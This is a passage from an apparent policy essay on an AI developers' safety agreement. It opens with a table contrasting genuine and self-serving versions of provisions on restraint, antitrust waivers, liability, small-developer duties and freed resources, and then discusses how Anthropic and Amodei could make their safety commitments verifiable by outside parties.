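| Members' own restraint | starts before the law binds rivals | waits until rivals have to follow | Anthropic has a 14-day wait; no other developer is known to have one |
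| Antitrust exemption | narrow, temporary and open to inspection | broad and permanent | Amodei asked for a narrow waiver; Law360 describes a broader request |
| Liability for harm | stays in place | ends for companies that follow the agreed rules | Amodei opposes any such protection |
| Duties for small developers | depend on how dangerous their models are | impose high fixed costs on everyone | SB 53 spares smaller companies its main duties |
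| Resources freed by slower research | go to safety work | go to profits | no developer has published figures that would settle this |

How developers use the freed resources may be the most revealing, because a slowdown for safety and a slowdown for profit can look the same from outside. If developers cut capability research and moved the computing power to safety, customers would get slower improvement but a safer product. If they kept the savings, the plaintiffs in *Buist* would have a much better case. Anthropic's decision to drop METR's planned check of how it divides its computing power makes this harder to judge, whatever the reason for it.

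Mowshowitz worries about what companies build even when they mean well, so their sincerity would not address his concern. Members would address it better by telling recruits and legislators what their agreement leaves out, and by saying in advance what would make them stop. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He could make that promise much more informative by describing the evidence that would convince him, and by letting someone with no stake in the company judge whether that evidence had appeared.
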